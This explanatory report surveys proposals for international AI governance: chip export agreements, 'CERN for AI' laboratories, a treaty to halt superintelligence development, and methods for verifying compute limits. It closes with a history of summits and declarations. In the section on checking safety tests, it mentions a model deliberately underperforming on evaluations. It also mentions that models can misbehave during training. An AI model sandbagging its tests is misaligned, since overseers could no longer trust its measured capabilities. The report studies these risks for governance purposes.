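Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain, they could enforce the rule without a UN vote. A country could not evade the rule by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated within a few years. Ordinary buyers would not notice the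 rule, because the restricted chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate by Belfield and his co-authors.

The agreement would begin with a register of chips, which would require reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members would then add records of who holds each chip, random audits, and security features built into the hardware. They would refuse chips to countries outside the agency only in the last phase.

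Such a system encourages smuggling and gives outsiders a reason to build their own supply chain. It also divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a technology and countries that are not, which critics of the NPT have complained about for decades. Belfield expects resentment in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many chips. He responds to the charge that the plan is hostile to China by arguing that export controls already deny China the best chips, while his agreement would let it earn access.

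#### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Critics have made three main objections to an "IAEA for AI". They say that states do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about that of the atomic bomb, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that tests of frontier models will supply evidence about the danger, that training needs enormous, visible data centres, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable.

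Belfield's reply about software is only partly convincing. Inspectors can count chips, as they count nuclear material, and they know what a given amount of enriched uranium can be used for. But nobody can tell what a model can do from the amount of computing power used to train it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* concludes that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the quantities that nuclear inspectors measure, so an AI agency could copy the IAEA's structure without having the kind of measurements the IAEA relies on. Belfield also admits that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers train frontier models with far less hardware.

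*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that Belfield's plan and several others also depend on technical mechanisms, such as metering inside the chip, that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. The early phases need none of these mechanisms, which is a good argument for starting there.

### Three laboratories called "CERN for AI"

People who want a "CERN for AI" agree on little beyond sharing the costs, as CERN's member states do. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage says the possible designs differ so much that they are hard to reason about together, and that he wondered whether to keep using the term. Three versions need separate treatment because they have different purposes.

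#### Safety research

In the first version, governments fund a laboratory that studies how to make AI safe and leaves building frontier models to companies. Chatham House says it could produce tests of how reliable models are, tools for auditors, and data for finding harmful biases, all of which companies have little commercial reason to supply. CERN's governance structure would suit such a laboratory. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, most decisions need a simple majority, and governments fund it directly.

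The institution would spend its first year acquiring computers, hiring staff and negotiating with AI companies. The computers are the easier part because a data centre can be expanded one rack at a time, whereas CERN's largest collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to build.

The laboratory's weakness is that it could not force a company to hand over its best model. Companies might refuse, or fear that thieves would copy the model from a less secure site. Researchers would also work away from where new dangers appear, and Ho and colleagues doubt that it is worth moving safety experts out of the leading companies. Supporters answer that an intergovernmental body could negotiate access on better terms than a university could, and compare models from several companies. Voluntary promises of access would be unreliable, so the laboratory probably needs national laws that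 require companies to open their models to it.

#### European competitiveness

The second version is industrial policy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that she wanted to "replicate the success of CERN". Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might not be included because it is outside the EU, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*.

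*Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be the EU and European Economic Area states, together with trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Member countries would keep ultimate control, and two boards of independent experts would oversee the mission and the release of systems. The laboratory would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, mainly from the EU, member countries and private partners. It would start by hiring internationally known leaders and running several risky research programmes in parallel, in the expectation that a few successes would justify the failures.

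*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), whose 29 authors include Bengio, proposes a broader coalition in which middle-sized economies would build frontier models together without the United States or China. It argues that these countries must otherwise either depend on foreign systems that the supplier can restrict or do without and fall behind. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure somewhat overstates the talent the coalition could draw on, since it includes people who left their home countries long ago and may not wish to return.

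The partnership's obvious weakness is funding. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. The think tank's budget would cover one such cluster, but American companies were expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership need not match that spending, citing DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending much less.

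Europe has started a smaller project. In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition to fund a single frontier model (European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026)). The winner gets up to 2.5% of the capacity of Europe's joint supercomputing programme for one year (*Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a notice from Portugal's science agency, FCT). The Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, which plans an open-source model for all 24 official EU languages (The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*).

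France, Germany and the Commission have also backed a separate European laboratory for frontier AI. It had attracted 30 leading researchers by January and was due to launch in late March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who have long campaigned for a CERN for AI, write in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives "fall far short of what is needed".

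#### A monopoly on frontier training

In the third version, a single international project trains frontier models, and its member countries ban anyone else in their territory from training them. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) summarises a plan that combines such a project with an inspection agency and limits on chip imports.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The treaty is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that several countries founded to own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) favours Intelsat over CERN as a model because AGI would serve mainly commercial rather than scientific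 purposes.

The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would buy shares and vote in proportion to them. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the goals it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders, so the United States could block them but not force them through. Countries that stayed outside but stopped training frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the profits. Other non-members would lose all trade related to AI.

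The project would begin with talks between the United States and a small group of democracies. It would then hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought thinks a large lead would let the project slow down for months at the most dangerous moments.

Bigger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, and China might respond by racing or trying to steal the models. Forethought accepts the earlier arrival in exchange for more control over what follows, and would offer outsiders benefits to weaken their motive to race. The plan looks bad if China refuses the offer, because the project would have sped up the race it was supposed to end.

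Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies, which he compares to the F-35 fighter programme. He thinks it would be more legitimate, safer and better for peace than a private or purely national project, but less feasible. He considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

#### The case against

Governments are most likely to fund a European competitor to existing developers, but this laboratory would probably do the least for safety. It would add another developer to the race, and one that starts behind has a reason to skimp on safety. A laboratory with a monopoly could slow the race, but only if rival companies merged their work and Washington agreed to share control. A safety laboratory avoids both problems, but it helps only if the main obstacle is a lack of research. If companies already know of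 precautions that they do not take, a law or treaty would achieve more, and a new laboratory could divert money and political attention from regulation.

Supporters of the European version answer that a country with its own frontier model has more influence when others negotiate the rules. Forethought thinks a sudden change in political mood could put a monopoly on the agenda, and wants a detailed plan ready by then. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving development to companies, with their shares spread among investors in many countries and a government framework over them. It argues that this is more practical than a new CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close.

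### An agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence

The most demanding design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on catastrophic risk from AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote an example treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop AI from advancing until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades.

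The United States and China would form an Executive Council and could admit others to it. The council would decide by consensus and pay for the regular budget. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections. In an emergency, its head could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Any other country could join as a party, without a seat on the council.

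Scher and colleagues think that leaving anyone out would defeat the purpose. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up if only the United States and China paused.

#### The limits

The agreement sorts training runs by their training compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
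|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed techniques |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

These limits are low. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, the model named in the 2023 pause letter, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the ceiling. Governments and draft laws had mostly used 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny, and the treaty would prohibit training above a hundredth of that. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using these models but could not improve them much.

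A rule on chips backs up the rule on training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre chips, would have to move to a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Someone could still cheat with a small hidden cluster, but 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years of uninterrupted work to reach 10²⁴.

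Better algorithms would undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10²² FLOP would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and the hidden cluster would need a week instead of two years. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make cheating harder to detect, though Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers.

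Within the first 120 days, every party to the agreement would have to find its large clusters, move them to declared sites and hand over a register of the chips, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls, then sanctions. If those failed, parties could use other means to disrupt a project, wording broad enough to cover sabotage or force.

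#### The missing political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their proposal: "There is not yet political will to implement this agreement." They also list drawbacks, including losing useful AI, ending the American lead, and exposing secrets to inspectors.

They reply that governments can begin with confidence-building and transparency and add the harder duties as concern grows. Leaders who became alarmed would then have a text ready to negotiate. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than regulators tolerate in the nuclear industry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) challenges the assumption that every state gains by continuing to race, whatever its rivals do, and uses game theory to examine when self-interest would favour a moratorium.

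A treaty may also be the wrong remedy, even if the danger is real. The proposal starts from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) observes that the book makes a much fuller case for the danger than for a treaty or for adopting one now. Scher and colleagues supply some of the missing argument. For instance, they would not rely on early AI systems to solve the safety problem, because the first ones may be too weak to help and stronger ones may be unsafe to trust.

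Their plan is also dated. They wanted to stop before AI could automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control running models as well as training them. Over the past year, AI systems have taken on a growing share of that research. If governments began negotiating a treaty now, it would probably need more intrusive rules than the draft has.

### What each design needs from Washington and Beijing

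| Design | Needed from Washington | Needed from Beijing | Possible without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Experts, and help in getting evidence from companies | The same | Reports based on published research and open models |
| Standards and inspection agency | Entry to the largest data centres, and export rules that favour compliant countries | Entry to Chinese data centres, though Belfield would start without it | Common tests, and import bans on AI from uncertified countries |
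| Laboratory for safety research | Laws or pressure that open companies' models to researchers | The same | Research on open models |
| Laboratory for European competitiveness | Continued sales of chips | Little | A model of its own, probably behind the frontier |
| Laboratory with a monopoly | Membership, and a ban on frontier training elsewhere in the country | An end to its own frontier training | Almost nothing, except a rival project |
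| Agreement to halt | Half the council, a stop to large training runs, and inspectors on its soil | The same | Chip registers at home, and early transparency measures |

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or chips, and Forethought counts on such threats to bring the United States into a shared project. Belfield is more doubtful, because America's East Asian allies rely on it for their defence against China and he does not think that other countries could easily replace that protection.

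### Would a strong world body be too powerful?

An institution that could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would itself have great power. The monopoly laboratory would own the most capable system. The inspection agency would help decide which countries may buy chips, and the halt agreement would let officials monitor computers and question researchers. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage of its own plan compared with leaving development to regulated private companies.

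Scher and colleagues answer by comparing their proposed agreement with what they expect to happen without it. They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it. A treaty that prevented this would leave power more widely spread, even with inspectors. The argument depends on superintelligence being fairly near. If it is many decades away or impossible, the treaty would bring surveillance without preventing any such concentration of power.

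Other replies rely on internal checks. In Forethought's proposed project, the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted model, so unlocking it would require six of them to agree. These checks would matter most against the United States, which would host half the data centres, but they would also be least reliable there, because a host that controls the building has time to look for a way around the shutdown switch.

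The halt agreement has a different gap. The United States and China can each veto the other, but they could also agree to exempt themselves, and no other country would have a vote to stop them. This is possible because the council appoints the head of the technical body, who may allow training runs above the ceiling for purposes he or she considers safe. The draft allows more council members only if both founders consent.

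## Whether an agreement on AI could be verified

A common objection to both an inspection agency and a halt to training is that nobody could check whether members were secretly breaking the rules. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey possible verification methods and estimate how feasible each one is and how many years of development it needs. They consider a state that spends billions of dollars on a secret AI project and perhaps billions more on evading the checks, and they aim to make a prohibited training run take such a state more than a hundred times as long.

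They think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even at short notice. But most of the mechanisms they describe need years of development, and until then inspectors would need close access to the machines to make up for the missing technology.

### From a training limit to a number of chips

A limit on training compute does not by itself tell inspectors how many chips to look for, because a few chips can do as much work as many if they run for longer:

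time = training limit ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly like an Nvidia H100, and utilisation is 40%. Ten thousand chips then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the limit in 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days. Sixteen chips, the largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored sites, need about five years. (At full speed they would need two.)

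| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |

Monitoring therefore matters most for large clusters. A country with an undeclared site of 10,000 chips could break the agreement before anyone had time to react, while a group with 16 chips would have to stay hidden for years.

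The lower an agreement sets its limit on training compute, the smaller the clusters inspectors must look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals, four of which would ban training above a fixed limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors could concentrate on sites with tens of thousands of chips or more under the highest limit, but under the lowest they would also have to find sites with a thousand chips, which could exceed the limit within a month.

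### Counting chips

New chips are the easier part of verification. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Belfield points out that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Inspectors could follow every chip from the factory to a data centre by its serial number. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a register of owners and locations in less than a year.

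Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, but it would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips.

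Chips could eventually report their own location. Servers at known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart expected development to take two to four years. The check's reliability depends on how well each chip protects the secret key it uses to identify itself, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect it well enough against a state.

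### Finding data centres

Governments would declare their data centres when they joined the agreement, and the other parties would then search for undeclared ones. Satellites can help because AI chips produce a lot of heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, with large cooling towers beside it. Such a site stands out because only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres in the United States have a cooling tower. One satellite image classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four of the smaller ones.

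Below that size, the signs quickly become harder to detect. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, because there are many more of them to check. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 chips.

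Scher and Thiergart therefore advise governments to track chips first and buildings second. They add that over 80% of data centres' electricity use is unrelated to AI, so a search for buildings would send inspectors to many irrelevant and sometimes secret sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the limit falls. If inspectors controlled every new chip, they would need to search only once, when the agreement began. Anything they missed would remain a problem, though, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips every year.

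These findings rest on public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the findings also mostly depend on nobody trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state would struggle to hide 100,000 chips, but they cannot rule it out.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Training a model involves the same basic arithmetic as inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, so inspectors who have found a cluster still have to work out which of the two it is doing.

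One way to check that chips were not used for a prohibited training run is to account for their time. The operator lists every job the chips have done, and inspectors confirm enough of the list to show that the remaining time is too short for such a run. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, so the operator would have to account for more than 99% of their time to show that fewer than 10²⁴ operations were unaccounted for. Even honest records may not be that exact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A training run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may really have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

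Inspectors could rerun short, randomly chosen segments of the declared work and compare the results, rather than check every job. If false entries covered just enough time to break the 10²⁴ limit, about 380 random segments of equal length would give a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. But the operator would have to hand over its code and model for these reruns, so they must take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. Building one that rival states trust would be a large project.

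Scher and Thiergart assess several ways to establish how chips are being used:

| Method | Their estimate of development time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors read the code | Little or none | Exposes the most valuable secrets |
| Limits on traffic between groups of chips | Less than a year | New training methods may need less traffic |
| Comparing power use and traffic with a baseline recorded while inspectors could see the code | Less than two years | Inspectors must see the code again after every major change |
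| Running samples of declared work again | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Chips that can do inference but not training | 1–4 years | Hard to make them useless for training |
| A secure processor that watches the AI chip | 2–5 years | Needs mass production of new hardware |

#### Tests on real hardware

Limits on network traffic rely on training needing far more communication between machines than inference, roughly 100,000 times as much for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. In large-scale training, groups of machines each work on part of the data and must share their corrections to the model after every step. Separate copies of a model running inference don't need to communicate with each other.

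Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether traffic between machines could distinguish training a model from running one (inference). They used two connected machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second when they trained language models, around 10 kilobytes a second when a model answered questions in text, and about 700 kilobytes a second when a model generated images. A limit of one megabyte a second therefore separated training from inference. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the machines exchange results only occasionally. It cut total traffic to about a hundredth, but the bursts were still far above the limit.

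The experiment confirms the principle on a very small scale, whereas commercial clusters use many more chips and larger models. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". They did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference with a little training, so traffic limits might not catch it.

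Network taps go further and record the content of traffic between machines as well as its volume. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention physical prototypes by two developers, Ulyssean and Amodo. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could use and technicians could quickly add to existing data centres. In the full working paper, taps capture evidence of the work, several different trusted computers repeat the calculations, and physical isolation keeps secrets from leaking. Naci Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists open engineering questions, such as whether the optical signal stays strong enough after the tap splits it and whether factories could make the equipment in time. He wants a demonstration on inference first. Taps can cover only chips that inspectors know about, and *Fingerprinting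 All AI Cluster IO* (2026) excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

#### Checks inside the chip

Inspectors would need to see much less if each chip contained a counter that recorded its operations, but neither these counters nor cryptographic proofs of what a training run did are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the counters, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. On that estimate, a programme that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034.

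#### Checking safety tests

Some agreements would require safety tests instead of limiting training, and inspectors would have to confirm that the model tested is the one in use. They could compare short digital fingerprints, which a computer calculates from the numbers that make up a model and which change if anyone alters it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that making this comparison secure would take one to four years. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data. This approach helps protect secrets but does not improve the tests themselves. A developer could make its model underperform on purpose, and researchers do not yet have a dependable way to bring out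 everything a model can do.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspections need no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers, and install cameras to check that nobody removes or alters anything. Scher and Thiergart think most of this could start within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre could start within two years. If inspectors are still unsure what a cluster is doing, the operator can switch it off, which is easy to verify but expensive if the chips were serving customers.

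Inspection visits take a lot of labour and show only what is happening on the day. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, found that international inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. It suggests continuous monitoring of computing power as the main check on AI, with visits in reserve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that it is enough if tampering with the monitoring equipment leaves traces, because even a state could hardly attack thousands of chips one by one. A flaw planted at the factory would be more serious, since it would affect the whole production run.

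People can reveal things that no instrument measures, such as whether a company follows a loosely worded safety promise. Inspectors could interview AI researchers and chip designers, as the draft treaty proposes, and notice if some had disappeared from public work. Whistleblowers would need a promise of asylum and a reporting channel their government cannot monitor. Governments could arrange all this in less than a year. Five of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. Like satellites, this method works least well for small sites, which employ few people who might talk. A lack of whistleblowers is also weak evidence that a country is complying, especially if it punishes dissent.

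### How quickly a limit weakens

Better algorithms make any fixed limit on computing power less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a rate at which the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, the 16 chips that would take five years to train a 10²⁴ FLOP model today could, three years from now, train an equally capable one in about 67 days. To keep the five-year delay, the agreement would by then have to reduce the permitted cluster from 16 chips to less than one. Lowering the limit can therefore only delay such training, and the delay would be shorter if AI systems sped up research on algorithms.

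Chip performance per watt also rises by about 60% a year, so a cluster with a given amount of computing power becomes smaller and harder to detect.

Distributed training, in which distant sites work on one model, also makes verification harder because inspectors can no longer ignore small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. A limit on training also misses later improvements. Adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used to train it, and a model can perform better simply by spending longer on each answer.

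How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. Developers with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so they will probably continue to have the most capable models. If governments mainly want to know what the frontier companies are doing, watching the largest clusters may be enough for many years. If they want to keep everyone below a fixed level of ability, they have to watch more places every year.

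### Whether states would accept the checks

The technical studies assume political consent. Scher and Thiergart assume that the major powers want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Such studies can show that verification is possible in principle, but not that states would accept it.

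The checks that could be used soonest tend to be the most intrusive. Inspectors could read code today, but Scher and Thiergart expect governments may come to guard that code as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons. Methods that reveal less need years of research, so a government that objects to intrusive inspections has a reason to fund that research now. Keeping AI data centres away from military sites would also make inspections easier to accept, and it costs least if planned before construction starts.

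Some objections would remain even with perfect technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will reject chips that a foreign authority could switch off. AMC Insights notes that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but a cluster of AI chips can also train medical models, so inspectors would be examining the ordinary business of hospitals and companies.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues bring together Chinese and Western researchers to look for verification arrangements that both countries could accept. They distinguish checks based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They conclude that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

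## Summits, declarations and UN bodies: what has been agreed

Governments have not agreed to limit the training or release of any frontier model, so most of the verification methods that researchers are working on would have nothing to check today. Since November 2023, governments have held a series of AI summits and set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue at the United Nations. They have also negotiated one treaty, but almost everything else they have signed is a declaration.

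### Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit was at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The 28 countries there, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published, states that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The signatories encouraged these developers to be transparent in "context-appropriate" ways, which left the companies a lot of room to decide what was appropriate.

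The governments also agreed to keep meeting. Arise TV reported that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and France a full one within a year. The Korean summit took place roughly on time and the French one three months late.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific promises of the series, and companies made most of them. Sixteen AI companies, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed voluntary safety commitments (Reuters' *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 companies*). They promised to halt their most advanced systems if they could not control the most extreme risks (SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit*). Each company would decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable and publish its policy before the next summit, in Paris.

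Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate statement in Seoul, but China did not. The signatories agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, the point at which a model would be too dangerous without further precautions, and to discuss proposals in Paris. The Paris summit ended without any shared thresholds, which would have given governments a common basis for limiting development.

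### A treaty with wide exemptions

The only binding text is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024 and opened for signature that September. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it.

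States that ratify the convention must assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. They must report their progress to a conference of the parties, starting within two years of joining. The convention does not limit training compute or capabilities, or provide for inspectors.

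Its exemptions remove much of what worries people about frontier AI:

- National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- States can choose whether to apply its duties directly to private companies or to deal with companies through other measures.

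The research exemption matters most for loss of control, because a model can misbehave during training or inside the company, long before customers can use it.

### Paris and Delhi

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the Paris summit of February 2025 as a move from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", which in practice meant getting people and companies to use AI. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The title of the summit's text, AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), broadly reflects its priorities. In the passage that DW (2025) quotes, "safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives for the kind of AI the signatories wanted.

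China supported the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against "excessive regulation". The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026. They included China, as well as the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both held out earlier. They could all accept the declaration because it consisted of voluntary initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. It included no provision for governments or companies to hold back a dangerous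 model.

### Evian and Geneva

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed AI at Evian in 2026 under the French presidency. The signatories of November's Paris Declaration listed that meeting among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". China is not a G7 member, so a G7 agreement can cover at most one of the two countries that matter most.

In July the United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting in Geneva open to every country. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. allAfrica reports that Guterres has since said 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls the Dialogue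 a rare opportunity when international cooperation is shrinking.

The Dialogue's two co-chairs wrote a summary of the Geneva meeting, but governments did not negotiate a joint text. The summary's recurring themes were the gap between rich and poor countries, computing power, skills, human rights and the protection of children. The Dialogue has no power to make or enforce rules. It next meets in New York in May 2027.

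*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) is by two people who led the safety discussions in Geneva, one of them Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora. They complain that the scientists who study the risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them work on "separate tracks". They want a formal channel between the two groups before the New York session, and a common safety baseline built from existing texts such as the Seoul commitments.

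### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. The Élysée published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The Dutch list has nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Other counts differ because the text stayed open for new signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and two weeks later Macron referred to 18 heads of state and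 government and 11 AI leaders.

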